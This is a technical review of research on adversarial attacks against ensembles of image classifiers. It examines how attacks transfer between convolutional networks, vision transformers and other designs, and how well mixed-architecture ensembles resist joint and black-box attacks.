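Ravikumar and colleagues also call the optimizer, the rule that updates a network's weights during training, critical to transfer. With a high-confidence version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, 88.3% of examples transferred from ResNet-18s trained with one common optimizer (SGD) to those trained with another (Adam), but only 14.9% transferred in the opposite direction. These are their most striking figures, but they deserve less weight because the perturbations made on the Adam networks were only about a quarter as long. Under PGD, which allowed perturbations of the same maximum size on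 both, the rates were 91.6% and 95.3%, respectively.

The largest reduction came from input quantization, which rounds each pixel value to a few permitted levels before the network receives it. With one bit per colour channel, each value has only two levels, so rounding removes a small perturbation unless it pushes the value across the threshold. Networks with one-bit or two-bit inputs were hard to fool with attacks made on other networks. However, accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images fell from 93.3% for an ordinary ResNet-18 to 88.2% with two bits and 78.3% with one. Quantizing a network's weights or internal signals instead had no consistent effect.

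Ravikumar and colleagues build an ensemble by averaging the two transfer rates for each pair of candidates and picking the models with the lowest averages. The ensemble decides by majority vote. For three members, this selected three ResNet-18 models, one ordinary, one with one-bit inputs and one with two-bit inputs. A different architecture, VGG-11, entered only as the fourth member.

At a budget of 0.01, this three-member ensemble was 8.43 times as robust as the ordinary network, but only 1.30 times as robust as the one-bit network alone and 1.36 times as robust as the two-bit one. Each quantized network alone was therefore more than six times as robust as the ordinary one. Most of the gain came from using more robust members, and combining them added a modest amount.

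The VGG-11 results should also be read with caution. PGD fooled the Adam-trained version on only about 3,300 test images, while the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled it on about 8,300. The Carlini–Wagner attack changed the most-altered pixel value by 0.027 on average, less than the 0.031 PGD was allowed. PGD evidently missed many adversarial examples within its budget, so the network's apparent resistance may be partly due to gradient masking.

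### How one member can dominate a joint attack

While testing these ensembles, Ravikumar and colleagues found a flaw, which they call gradient domination, in the usual joint attack. When an attacker averages the members' gradients, a member with large gradients can determine the result almost alone.

Suppose the loss gradients of three members at one pixel are +10, −1 and −1. Their average is positive, so the attack brightens the pixel, although darkening it would raise the loss of two of the three members. Ravikumar and colleagues reduce each gradient to its sign before averaging. The signs +1, −1 and −1 average to a negative number, so the attack darkens the pixel. This takes no extra computation and raised the attack's success rate by up to 56%. The advantage was greatest at small budgets and mostly disappeared by a budget of about 0.03.

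They also tried changing only the pixels on which all members agree, but this worked less well as ensembles grew. If the signs were independent, three members would agree on a quarter of the pixels and ten members on about one in 500, leaving the attacker very few pixels to change.

Gradient domination may have contributed to the failed attack by Strauss and colleagues, who averaged gradients this way. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a member that is confidently right has a small gradient and a member that is already wrong has a large one. An attack that averages them can therefore keep targeting members it has already fooled. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and Bailey (2020) found a related problem inside single models, where the gradient of one term in the attacker's loss can outweigh that of another. Six of the 17 defences they examined were susceptible.

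Attacks that rely on averaging may make mixed ensembles look stronger than they are, because networks of different designs are more likely to have gradients of different sizes and directions, which would make averaging work less well. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) gives widely differing gradient directions as the main reason earlier ensemble attacks transferred poorly across architectures. It proposes an attack that combines gradients from the image regions each model attends to with gradients from the regions it neglects, since convolutional networks and vision transformers tend to concentrate on different regions. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this attack outperformed two leading ensemble attacks by an average of 15.0% and 9.6%. A mixed ensemble that looked strong under an older joint attack may therefore look weaker under a newer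 one.

### Does vulnerability fall as members are added?

In *Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness*, Wu, Chow and colleagues (2023) present a theorem supporting heterogeneous ensembles. They define an ensemble's vulnerability as the largest change in its members' average loss that a perturbation within the budget can cause, averaged over inputs. For small budgets, vulnerability is proportional to the length of the members' average gradient. Gradients that point in unrelated directions partly cancel, which shortens their average.

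Let σ (sigma) be the typical length of one member's gradient, and suppose that every pair of members has the same correlation ρ (rho) between gradients. For N members, the theorem then gives a vulnerability proportional to

σ √((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

If the gradients are uncorrelated, the ensemble's vulnerability is σ/√N, so an ensemble of four is half as vulnerable as a single network. If they are perfectly correlated, vulnerability stays at σ however many members there are. For a correlation ρ between these extremes, vulnerability levels off at σ√ρ as members are added.

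| Correlation between gradients | 3 members | 10 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each entry is an ensemble's vulnerability relative to that of a single member. Even with a correlation of 0.04, an ensemble of any size is at most five times as hard to attack as one model by this measure.

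The argument closely follows one in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, where Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) proved the corresponding result for one network performing several tasks. They call the independent case idealistic and treat it as an upper bound on robustness.

Wu and colleagues also assume that gradients have zero mean, which they justify by saying that a well-trained model has converged. But convergence concerns the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, whereas an attacker uses the gradient with respect to the pixels. If the members' pixel gradients share a nonzero mean, averaging does not remove it, even when the members are otherwise independent. The theorem further assumes that all members' gradients follow the same distribution, which is least plausible when their architectures differ. The formula does not include architecture, so ten networks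 of one design would do as well as ten different ones if their gradients were equally correlated. Whether mixing designs lowers ρ therefore has to be measured.

The experiments do not measure it. Wu and colleagues tested object detectors, which locate and label the objects in a picture, and scored how well they did this by mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their main ensemble combined SSD512, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, three detectors built on different convolutional networks. They attacked one detector at a time on 500 images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

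An attack that made SSD512 mislabel objects cut its score from 73.1 to 1.2, while the ensemble's score fell from 86.0 to 65.9. Adding a fourth detector raised the ensemble's score under attack to 68.4. Adding a semantic segmentation model instead, which assigns a class to every pixel, raised it to 71.8, which suggests that a model trained for another task helped more than another detector did. But each attack targeted only one member, so the others could still outvote it. Wu and colleagues did not attack the members jointly or test three copies of one detector with different seeds. The results show that a mixed ensemble can still work when one member fails, but a homogeneous ensemble might have done so too.

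The effect of the combination rule can easily be mistaken for an effect of diversity. An ensemble of just SSD512 and YOLOv3 fell to 40.0 under the same attack, and Wu and colleagues attribute the steep drop to its lower diversity score. But their rule accepts a detection if at least half the members support it, so the attacked detector needs a second vote in an ensemble of three but not in an ensemble of two.

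### How different the members have to be

Adversarial examples made on one convolutional network seem to transfer less well to networks from separate design lineages. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) tested all 306 source-target pairs of 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that most adversarial examples transferred only between closely related designs. Examples made on VGG networks, however, transferred widely. The drop also does not always occur between lineages, since attacks transferred well among Li and colleagues' three supervised networks, which come from separate ones.

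*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) makes a finer comparison, using ordinary mistakes on unattacked images. It paired a ResNet-50 with dozens of other models, mostly of similar accuracy (74–78% on ImageNet), and counted the images that only one model of each pair got right. The count was lowest when the models differed only in their seed. It rose with a change of training settings, then architecture, then training objective, and was highest with a change of training dataset. The effects of these changes are not cleanly separated, because a new architecture often needs new training settings, and the models with the most distinct errors tended to differ in both objective and dataset.

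They found the same order in the networks' internal features. They pooled the ResNet-50's features with a second network's and kept the least redundant ones. To reach 76% accuracy, they needed 2,304 features if the second network differed only in its random seed, 1,392 if it had another architecture, and 512 if it was trained on another dataset.

Filipiuk and Singh (2022), in *Exploring Diversity in Neural Architectures for Safety*, looked at larger differences in design. They drew pairs from two convolutional networks, two vision transformers and two MLP-Mixers, which process image patches using only fully connected layers, and averaged each pair's outputs. They tested the pairs on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on versions degraded by effects such as blur, noise and weather. Pairs of a convolutional network and a vision transformer did best overall. For instance, the smaller convolutional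 network did better on ordinary photographs when paired with the smaller transformer than with the larger convolutional network, even though the transformer was the less accurate of the two partners. Transformers also coped better with heavy blur, while convolutional networks coped better with altered contrast.

Filipiuk and Singh warn that a high diversity score can simply mean that one model is inaccurate. If one model is right on 90% of images and another on 60%, the first must be right where the second is wrong on at least 30% of images, however similar their designs. The MLP-Mixers looked the most diverse largely for this reason.

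These natural errors are only a rough guide to adversarial ones. Blur isn't chosen to fool the models, so members with different weak points will often correct each other's errors, but an attacker can search for the rare perturbation that fools them all. Even against transferred attacks, variety doesn't guarantee a benefit. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), ensembles of network intrusion detectors averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.87 on the robustness test, below that of some individual models, including a set of decision trees and a neural network. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) found that attacks made on neural networks also transfer to classifiers that rely on hand-designed image features, which differ more from neural networks than neural architectures differ from each other.

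## A vision transformer paired with a residual network

The networks in the first mixed ensembles differed by a few layers or filters. Vision transformers allowed a much larger difference, since by 2020 they classified images about as accurately as the best convolutional networks but relied mainly on attention instead of convolution. In 2021 Mahmood and colleagues measured how often adversarial examples transfer between the two families, then attacked an ensemble made of one large network from each. They concluded that such an ensemble is not secure against a white-box attacker but is very hard for a black-box attacker to fool. The first conclusion has held up well, but the second is less certain, and the low transfer rates behind both may be due as much to training as to architecture.

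### Models, budgets and transfer rates

The experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) used eight networks. Three were pure vision transformers. ViT-B-32 and ViT-B-16 have 12 layers and divide the image into patches 32 and 16 pixels wide, respectively, while ViT-L-16 has 24 layers and 16-pixel patches. The fourth was a hybrid that joins self-attention layers to a ResNet-50. Two more, BiT-50x1 and BiT-101x3, were Big Transfer models, which are residual convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million photographs, and then adapted to the smaller dataset. The vision transformers had the same pretraining. The last two, ResNet-56 and ResNet-164, were ordinary residual networks without this pretraining. The ImageNet experiments used seven networks, including two versions of ViT-L-16, one for images 224 pixels wide and one for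 images 512 pixels wide.

The attacks could change each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 0.031 (about 8/255) for the two CIFAR datasets and 0.062 (about 16/255) for ImageNet. Within these limits, the strongest white-box attacks reduced every network's robust accuracy to zero, so any protection from an ensemble had to come from its members failing on different perturbations.

To measure transfer, the researchers took 1,000 images that both networks of a pair classified correctly and attacked the first network in three ways: with FGSM, with PGD, and with the momentum iterative method (MIM), which carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps so that one misleading gradient has less influence. They reported the highest of the three rates. The table gives a selection for CIFAR-10. Each row is the network under attack, and each column is the network that then received the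 images. (The paper's text describes rows and columns the other way round from its caption, but the figures it quotes fit the caption.)

| Attack made on | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | BiT-50x1 | BiT-101x3 | ResNet-56 | ResNet-164 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 99.6% | 88.9% | 43.4% | 45.0% | 13.9% | 14.0% |
| ViT-L-16 | 78.4% | 89.6% | 42.5% | 44.7% | 13.0% | 14.8% |
| BiT-50x1 | 10.9% | 5.7% | 100.0% | 51.4% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
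| BiT-101x3 | 20.3% | 13.7% | 75.9% | 100.0% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| ResNet-56 | 9.0% | 5.3% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 85.9% | 87.2% |
| ResNet-164 | 8.1% | 5.0% | 22.3% | 11.2% | 83.6% | 85.7% |

When a network is paired with itself, the attack came from a separately trained copy. Some of these rates may be too high to serve as a baseline for homogeneous ensembles, because copies of a pretrained network may well have started from the same pretrained weights, which would make them more alike than two networks trained from scratch.

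Transfer was high among the transformers and among the ResNets, and mostly low elsewhere. It also differed by direction. Attacks made on ViT-L-16 fooled BiT-101x3 on 44.7% of images, while attacks made on BiT-101x3 fooled ViT-L-16 on only 13.7%. The lower figure may be slightly off, because FGSM and PGD have identical results there and both look out of line with neighbouring entries. MIM gave 12.0%, and *Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) measured 12.3% for the same pair. The asymmetry holds with any of these figures. The higher rate matters more to a defender, because an attacker who has both networks can choose which one to start from.

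Even that rate depended on the attack. From ViT-L-16 to BiT-101x3, PGD transferred on 18.3% of images and FGSM on 19.9%, less than half the rate for MIM. The attacker can also benefit from choosing which model to make the examples on. Examples made on the hybrid, which combines both operations, fooled BiT-50x1 on 61.0% of images and ViT-L-16 on 51.5%, so attacking a single network worked fairly well against each family.

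Mahmood and colleagues also considered why transfer between families should be low. A self-attention layer can in principle compute a convolution, so a transformer need not learn a different function from a convolutional network. To check whether the functions differ in practice, they plotted each network's predictions around one image per dataset, moving along the gradient in one direction and along random noise in the other. The plots differ between families. But the plot for BiT-152x4, the largest BiT model, shows the correct class everywhere, although the strongest attacks fooled that network every time. A two-dimensional slice of image space can evidently miss the adversarial examples altogether, so the plots give little evidence about whether two networks share them.

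### A tempting calculation

The ImageNet ensemble consisted of the 512-pixel ViT-L-16 and BiT-152x4, with a random choice of member for each input. MIM fooled the transformer on 100% of images, and 26.3% of the resulting images also fooled BiT-152x4. If the ensemble picks each member half the time, the attack should succeed at an average rate of

(100% + 26.3%) / 2 = 63.15%

Just adding a second, equally breakable network would then raise robust accuracy from zero to 36.85%. Mahmood and colleagues present this reasoning in order to reject it. It assumes an attacker who knows both networks but attacks only one.

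Dbouk and Shanbhag's formula for randomized pairs shows where the mistake lies. When an attacker can always fool each member separately, the best possible attack succeeds at a rate of 1 − P/2, where P is the share of images on which no single perturbation fools both. The figure of 63.15% follows if P is 73.7%. The calculation therefore assumes that if an attack on the transformer did not fool BiT-152x4, no perturbation could have fooled both. A single-source attack provides no evidence for that, because it targets only one model.

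### The self-attention gradient attack

Mahmood and colleagues did look for one. Their joint attack, the self-attention gradient attack (SAGA), changes the image in small steps. At each step it moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of a blended gradient, which for one convolutional network and one transformer is

G = α₁ ∇L₁ + α₂ φ ⊙ ∇L₂

Here ∇L₁ is the gradient of the convolutional network's loss with respect to the pixels, and ∇L₂ is the same gradient for the transformer. The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much the attack concentrates on each member, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. With more members, the formula has more terms.

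The remaining factor, φ, is a map of where the transformer's attention goes. To compute it, the attacker averages each layer's attention weights over its parallel attention units, then mixes the result equally with an identity matrix, which represents the shortcut that carries each patch through the layer unchanged. The attacker multiplies these matrices across all layers to estimate how much each part of the image contributes to the final answer, then multiplies that estimate by the image. The map shifts the transformer's share of the perturbation towards the regions that the transformer uses.

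The attack's success depended heavily on the weights. With equal weights on CIFAR-10, BiT-101x3 classified only 0.1% of the attacked images correctly, but ViT-L-16 still classified 94.9% correctly. The attack in effect targeted BiT alone, which is the gradient domination that Ravikumar and colleagues had described in small convolutional ensembles. Setting the weights to 0.0002 for BiT and 0.9998 for the transformer reduced the accuracy of both to about 25%. The 5,000-to-1 ratio partly reflects the scale of the attention map, so it isn't a direct comparison of gradient sizes, but it does show how badly an attack with equal weighting can fail when members have different architectures.

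| Result of SAGA | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that fooled the transformer | 72.7% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| Images that fooled BiT | 75.3% | 85.5% | 88.0% |
| Reported success rate | 74.0% | 84.4% | 91.8% |
| Smallest possible share that fooled both | 48.0% | 68.8% | 74.7% |

The reported success rate is the average over the two members, because one of them is chosen at random. For ImageNet, the paper's text reports 91.8%, but the members' separate results in the supplement average 87.3%. Both figures are far above the predicted 63.15%.

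The last row doesn't appear in the paper but follows from the first two. If 72.7% of images fooled one member and 75.3% fooled the other, at least 48.0% must have fooled both. For those images, the large transformer and the large convolutional network had a shared adversarial subspace. The true share could be higher, because a better attack could find shared perturbations that SAGA missed.

SAGA also did well against a pair with much lower transfer. Between ViT-L-16 and ResNet-164 on CIFAR-10, single-source attacks transferred at 14.8% in one direction and 5.0% in the other, compared with 44.7% and 13.7% for ViT-L-16 and BiT-101x3. Yet SAGA's average success rate was higher on the ResNet pair, at 85.0%, than on the BiT pair, at 74.0%. This is probably because ResNet-164 was easier to fool, since FGSM had already reduced its robust accuracy to 29.0% and that of BiT-101x3 only to 85.2%. Two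 pairs don't establish a pattern, but they show that ranking ensembles by transfer rate can put them in the wrong order.

The comparison between SAGA and the simpler joint attack it outperformed doesn't show how much the attention map contributed, because the simpler attack lacked both the map and the tuned weights. An earlier ensemble had also failed completely under a joint attack. In *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (2020), a defence with five base models dropped to a success rate of zero on CIFAR-10 once the attacker knew all five, even when the defence drew a new team at random for every query.

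### How far to trust the black-box results

SAGA needs the parameters of both members. Mahmood and colleagues also tried two black-box attacks on the same mixed pairs to find out what an attacker could do without those parameters.

The first was RayS, a query attack. The attacker submits altered versions of an image, sees only the predicted label, and uses it to search for a direction in which a small perturbation changes that label. With 10,000 queries per image, the mixed ensemble's robust accuracy was higher than a single model's by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. The ensemble's accuracy on unattacked images stayed close to its members', at 98.2% on CIFAR-10.

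Much of these large gains could come from choosing a member at random for each query, rather than from the difference in architecture. RayS is designed for a model that always gives the same answer for the same image. When a trial image fools one member but not the other, the ensemble's answer depends on which member it picks, and this can send the search in the wrong direction. If the members disagree on ten queries in a row, the chance that the same member answers all ten is only 1 in 512.

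The paper's figures imply that something like this happened. Against single networks on CIFAR-10, the RayS attack reduced robust accuracy to 3.7% for BiT-101x3 and 14.5% for ViT-L-16. Suppose it had worked just as well on BiT-101x3 inside the ensemble and had never fooled the transformer. Choosing a member at random would then have given the right answer on about 52% of images, the average of 3.7% and 100%. But robust accuracy rose by 66.5 points, so it must have been at least 66.5%. Even if the two members had no weakness in common, that would explain only part of the result, so the attack must also have failed against members that it normally defeats.

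A fair test would compare this ensemble with ones that choose randomly between two transformers or between two BiT models. The main text refers to further ensembles in the supplement, but the supplement reports RayS only for single networks, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from mixing families. An attacker could also adapt by repeating each query a few times to learn whether the members disagree. This would take more queries, but it would help identify perturbations that fool both.

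The second attack relied on transfer. The attacker had all of the training images, used the ensemble to label them, trained a substitute network on those labels and attacked the substitute with MIM. Random choice between the members matters less here because both label ordinary images almost identically. The most effective substitute was a ViT-B-32 with the same pretraining as the members. On CIFAR-10, the only dataset used for this computationally heavy attack, the ensemble kept a robust accuracy of 57%, 26.2 percentage points higher than a single model.

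That figure probably also overstates the ensemble's robustness. In the transfer experiment, MIM examples made on an ordinary ViT-B-32 fooled ViT-L-16 on 75.5% of images and BiT-101x3 on 62.0%. If the ensemble chooses between the two at random, the average success rate is nearly 69%, which would leave a robust accuracy of about 31%. An attacker with all the training images and access to the same pretraining could have trained a ViT-B-32 directly, without querying the ensemble. Differences in training between the two experiments may account for the gap, but the stronger attack is still the better measure of the ensemble's robustness.

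### Architecture or pretraining?

Attacks did not pass easily between BiT and ResNet, even though both are residual convolutional networks. Examples made on BiT-50x1 fooled ResNet-56 on 7.0% of images, and examples made on ResNet-56 fooled BiT-50x1 on 22.5%. Examples made on ViT-L-16, a transformer, fooled BiT-50x1 on 42.5% of images and ResNet-56 on 13.0%. BiT-50x1 was therefore more vulnerable to attacks made on the transformer than to those made on the other residual network, which suggests that a network's main operation does not determine which weaknesses it has.

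BiT and the transformers share their pretraining. BiT also differs from an ordinary ResNet in how it normalizes its internal signals, in its much greater width, and in its input size. Xu and colleagues report an input of 160 by 128 pixels for their BiT-101x3, whereas CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32. They suggest that the unusual input size and the pretraining may explain why attacks seldom transferred between this network and spiking neural networks, whose units either fire or stay silent instead of passing on a graded signal.

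Their measurements allow a rough separation of training from architecture, because they include a ResNet-20 and a VGG-16, both apparently trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

| Pair on CIFAR-10 | Both convolutional? | Similar training data? | Transfer in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 and ResNet-20 | Yes | Yes | 83.1% and 82.2% |
| ResNet-20 and BiT-101x3 | Yes | No | 29.3% and 9.7% |
| ViT-L-16 and BiT-101x3 | No | Yes | 44.2% and 12.3% |
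| ViT-L-16 and ResNet-20 | No | No | 15.2% and 13.7% |

In each row, the first direction runs from the first network named to the second. Two convolutional networks of different designs shared most of their weaknesses when they were trained similarly. When one of the two was pretrained at large scale, transfer fell to well under a third, about as low as between a transformer and a convolutional network. Changing the training, without changing the architecture family, was therefore enough to produce the effect that the mixed ensemble was supposed to get from architecture.

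Architecture still seems to matter. Among networks with the same pretraining, attacks made on ViT-B-16 fooled ViT-L-16 about twice as often as they fooled either BiT model, and attacks made on BiT-101x3 fooled BiT-50x1 on 75.9% of images but ViT-L-16 on no more than 13.7%. Input size and other settings may explain some of this difference, but probably not all of it, because it is large. The table is also far from a controlled experiment, since its four pairs are made up of individual networks that differ in many ways.

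In a preliminary test of their substitute networks, Mahmood and colleagues attacked ViT-L-16 through a ViT-B-32 trained with a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images. When the substitute had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, its attacks reduced the robust accuracy of ViT-L-16 to 53.0%. Without pretraining, the same design left it at 92.4%. Attacks from a VGG-16 trained from scratch, which has no self-attention, were more effective than those from the unpretrained transformer, reducing robust accuracy to 84.4%. The gap between the two transformers may not come entirely from shared pretraining, since a transformer trained from scratch on so few images is likely to be a poor classifier and therefore a poor basis for crafting attacks on any model. But sharing an architecture was clearly not enough for attacks to transfer.

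Input size also affected how well attacks transferred. On ImageNet, attacks made on the 224-pixel ViT-L-16 fooled the smaller ViT-B-16 on 90.9% of images but fooled the 512-pixel version of ViT-L-16 on only 64.5%. Attacks made on the 512-pixel version fooled the 224-pixel version on 43.4%. Resizing an image blurs fine detail, and a perturbation consists largely of fine detail, so two models with the same architecture can look diverse only because they work at different resolutions.

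The most damaging result for the ImageNet ensemble is that BiT-152x4 was hard to fool with attacks transferred from any of the six other networks, not only the transformer. Attacks made on the transformer fooled it 26.3% of the time, the figure used in the calculation above, but the rates for all six networks fell between 24.4% and 27.4%. Attacks made on BiT-50x1, a smaller model from the same family, transferred at 24.9%. For attacks transferred to BiT-152x4, a partner from its own family would therefore have done just as well as the transformer.

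Low transfer of adversarial examples is equally useful to a defender whether it comes from differences in pretraining or in architecture, but the defender needs to know the cause to decide what to vary. A defender who attributes it to architecture might combine a transformer and a convolutional network with identical pretraining and input size, and get much less protection than the published rates suggest.

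### Later attacks on both families

SAGA's main weakness is that the attacker must find good weights by hand and use the same ones for every image. Xu and colleagues removed this limitation with an attack called mixed dynamic spiking estimation (MDSE). It blends gradients in the same way, including the attention map, but gives each member a separate weight for every pixel of every image. After each step, it adjusts those weights to reduce the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class.

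The MDSE attack is designed for ensembles that include spiking neural networks. A spiking unit switches abruptly, so it has no useful gradient, and the attacker must replace the switch with a smooth curve to compute one. Against one spiking version of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, one attack succeeded on 94.6% of images with the best curve and 17.4% with the worst. An ensemble with an unusual member can therefore look robust only because its evaluators computed a poor gradient, which is a form of gradient masking. MDSE tries several curves at each step and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

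In these experiments, an attack succeeded only if one image fooled both members, a stricter standard than SAGA's average. For ViT-L-16 paired with a spiking residual network on CIFAR-10, at the same budget of 0.031, the best single-source attack fooled both on 12.5% of images and MDSE fooled both on 96.8%. With BiT-101x3 in place of the transformer, the rates were 17.3% and 95.7%. On ImageNet, MDSE reached 97.3% against a transformer and a spiking network. In all these pairs, nearly every image could be altered to fool both members, although the members differed in their basic unit of computation as well as in their training.

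The comparison with SAGA is less informative. SAGA fooled both members of the first pair on 23.9% of images, but Xu and colleagues ran it with equal weights, the setting that had already failed on CIFAR-10 in the original experiments. An older ensemble attack, which combines momentum with random resizing of the image, reached 82.8% on a VGG-16 and a spiking ResNet, close to MDSE's 88.4%. Xu and colleagues didn't test the original pair of a transformer and a BiT model, so we don't know how far MDSE would improve on SAGA's 74.0%, though the other results make a higher figure likely.

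MDSE did far worse when both members were adversarially trained. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, fooled one spiking residual network on 56.0% of CIFAR-10 images and another on 100%. MDSE fooled both together on 25.4%. Although both were residual networks, this pair resisted a joint attack much better than any mixed pair whose members had ordinary training.

The evidence on black-box attacks has also changed with NAMEA, the attack in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, which uses both the regions a network attends to and those it neglects. The attack relies on a difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers. Covering the regions of ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-18 relied on reduced the accuracy of other convolutional networks by up to 30%, but reduced that of vision transformers by less than 10%.

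NAMEA exploits this by computing two gradients. It gets the first by attacking a set of substitute networks one at a time, as usual. It gets the second by filling the regions that a substitute relies on with random noise, so that the network has to classify the image from the rest, and attacking again. The final perturbation combines both gradients. Leaving out the second gradient lowered the average success rate by 9.2%, and leaving out the first lowered it by 7.4%.

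The substitutes were two small vision transformers and two convolutional networks, and the attacker had no access to the targets. At a budget of 8/255, with momentum and random resizing added, the attack fooled nine unseen vision transformers at an average rate of 77.5% and eight unseen convolutional networks at 83.7%. Averaging the substitutes' outputs instead gave rates of 50.0% and 63.5%.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* includes a ViT-B and a BiT-50x1 among its targets, but does not report an attack on a mixed ensemble used as a defence. Its attack, NAMEA, fooled the two networks at rates of 72.7% and 86.0%. Against an ensemble that picked one of them at random, the expected success rate would be the average, about 79%. The rates may include some photographs that the networks already misclassified, which would inflate them a little. Even so, the attack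 needed no queries or knowledge of either network, and it used half the perturbation budget that Mahmood and colleagues had allowed on ImageNet.

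## Attack transfer among 69 image classifiers and beyond

The transfer rates between vision transformers and residual networks came from only a few networks, which differed in pretraining and input size as well as in design. In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022; final version 2024), Hwang, Han and colleagues attacked 69 ImageNet classifiers and tried each attack on the other 68. The pool included convolutional networks, transformers, mixtures of the two, and designs found by automated search. Attacks transferred least between different designs, but differences in training probably account for much of the effect.

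To compare networks A and B, Hwang and colleagues take the images that both classify correctly, attack A on each of them, and record the percentage that B then misclassifies, t(A→B). They do the same in the other direction, average the two percentages and take the natural logarithm:

score(A, B) = ln [ (t(A→B) + t(B→A)) / 2 ]

A small minimum value avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If every attack transfers in both directions, the score is ln 100, or about 4.61. Halving the transfer rate lowers the score by 0.69.

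The score averages the two directions, so it doesn't show any difference between them. For example, the rates of 44.7% and 13.7% between ViT-L-16 and BiT-101x3 would become a single score of 3.37. A one-direction version of the score had a correlation of 0.82 with the full score, so direction matters, but not enough to reorder the pairs completely.

Every network in the pool had an ImageNet accuracy between 79% and 83%, so none could look distinctive just because it was much less accurate. The selection rules also excluded networks that used extra training data, unusual input sizes or distillation (training one network to copy another). Hwang and colleagues used the same attack throughout, 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255, on 5,000 images.

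They also checked whether the choice of attack affected the scores. On eight of the networks, scores from PGD correlated at 0.98 with scores from AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. This suggests the ranking of pairs is stable, but a stronger attack could still raise every rate without changing the ranking. Mahmood and colleagues, for instance, more than doubled one transfer rate by adding momentum to the attack.

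### Seeds, training and design

For comparison, Hwang and colleagues measured transfer between networks of the same design, using many copies of ResNet-50 and of ViT-S, a small vision transformer. The last column of the table shows their average scores converted back into percentages.

| Networks compared | Average score | Approximate transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, different seeds | 4.23 | 69% |
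| ResNet-50, different hyperparameters | 4.05 | 57% |
| ResNet-50, different training regimes | 3.27 | 26% |
| ViT-S, different seeds | 4.21 | 67% |
| ViT-S, different hyperparameters | 4.22 | 68% |
| ViT-S, different training regimes | 3.44 | 31% |
| All 69 architectures | 2.73 | 15% |

Hyperparameters here are settings such as the learning rate. A change of training regime is larger and may involve altering the training images in new ways or learning without labels.

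The percentages are approximate because the published scores are averages of logarithms, and converting such an average back to a percentage understates the average transfer rate. For example, rates of 5% and 45% average 25%, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 15%. The error is larger when rates vary widely, as they probably do among 69 architectures. However, the 2.73 figure includes closely related pairs such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, so the average for pairs from different families is probably lower.

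Hwang and colleagues conclude that using a new architecture adds diversity more efficiently than retraining an old one. The ordering in the table supports this, but the 69 networks also differ in how they were trained, as they acknowledge, so the 15% reflects both design and training. Changing only the training regime produces nearly two thirds of the drop in score from 4.23 to 2.73 for a ResNet-50, and about half for ViT-S.

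These shares may overstate the role of training in the main pool. The ResNet-50 group included two models trained on about a billion unlabelled images, and the ViT-S group included a distilled model. The rules for the 69 networks excluded both kinds of model. Isolating the effect of architecture would require training many architectures with one recipe. The evidence so far suggests that differences in architecture reduce transfer beyond what differences in training do, but by much less than the full drop from 69% to 15%.

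### Which parts of a design matter

Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 components, such as its base design, its activation function and the layer that first processes the image. They fitted a regression model that predicts a pair's score from the components on which the two networks differ. They then shuffled one component at a time to see how much the predictions changed.

The base design (convolutional, transformer and so on) mattered most for attack transfer. The input layer and input size mattered about as much as the normalization method, the activation function or the presence of attention. Depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately to reduce computation, mattered little.

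These components tend to occur together, so their separate effects are hard to distinguish. For instance, every network that the paper lists as a plain transformer uses the same normalization method and activation function. Input size also may not count as part of the architecture, since a defender can change it while keeping the same design.

The researchers also used the scores to sort the networks into ten groups, which didn't follow the architecture families exactly. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, ended up among transformers and hybrids. Like several of them, it first cuts the image into patches 4 pixels wide, and it uses the same normalization and activation function. ViT-B-32, a transformer, ended up in a mostly convolutional group. A defender who paired ConvNeXt-T with the transformer Swin-T, which is in the same group, would have two architecture families but probably more shared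 weaknesses than an average pair.

### Ensembles tested without an attack

Hwang and colleagues built ensembles from the 69 networks by averaging their outputs, but tested these ensembles only on ordinary photographs. An ensemble of five networks from five different groups made 14.11% fewer errors than its members did on average. The reduction was 12.58% for five networks from one group and 14.01% for five chosen at random.

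These are relative reductions. The members were wrong on roughly 19% of images, so drawing them from five groups instead of one lowered the ensemble's error by about 0.3 percentage points. Compared with choosing members at random, it lowered the error by about 0.02 points, so a random choice from such a varied pool already gives most of the benefit.

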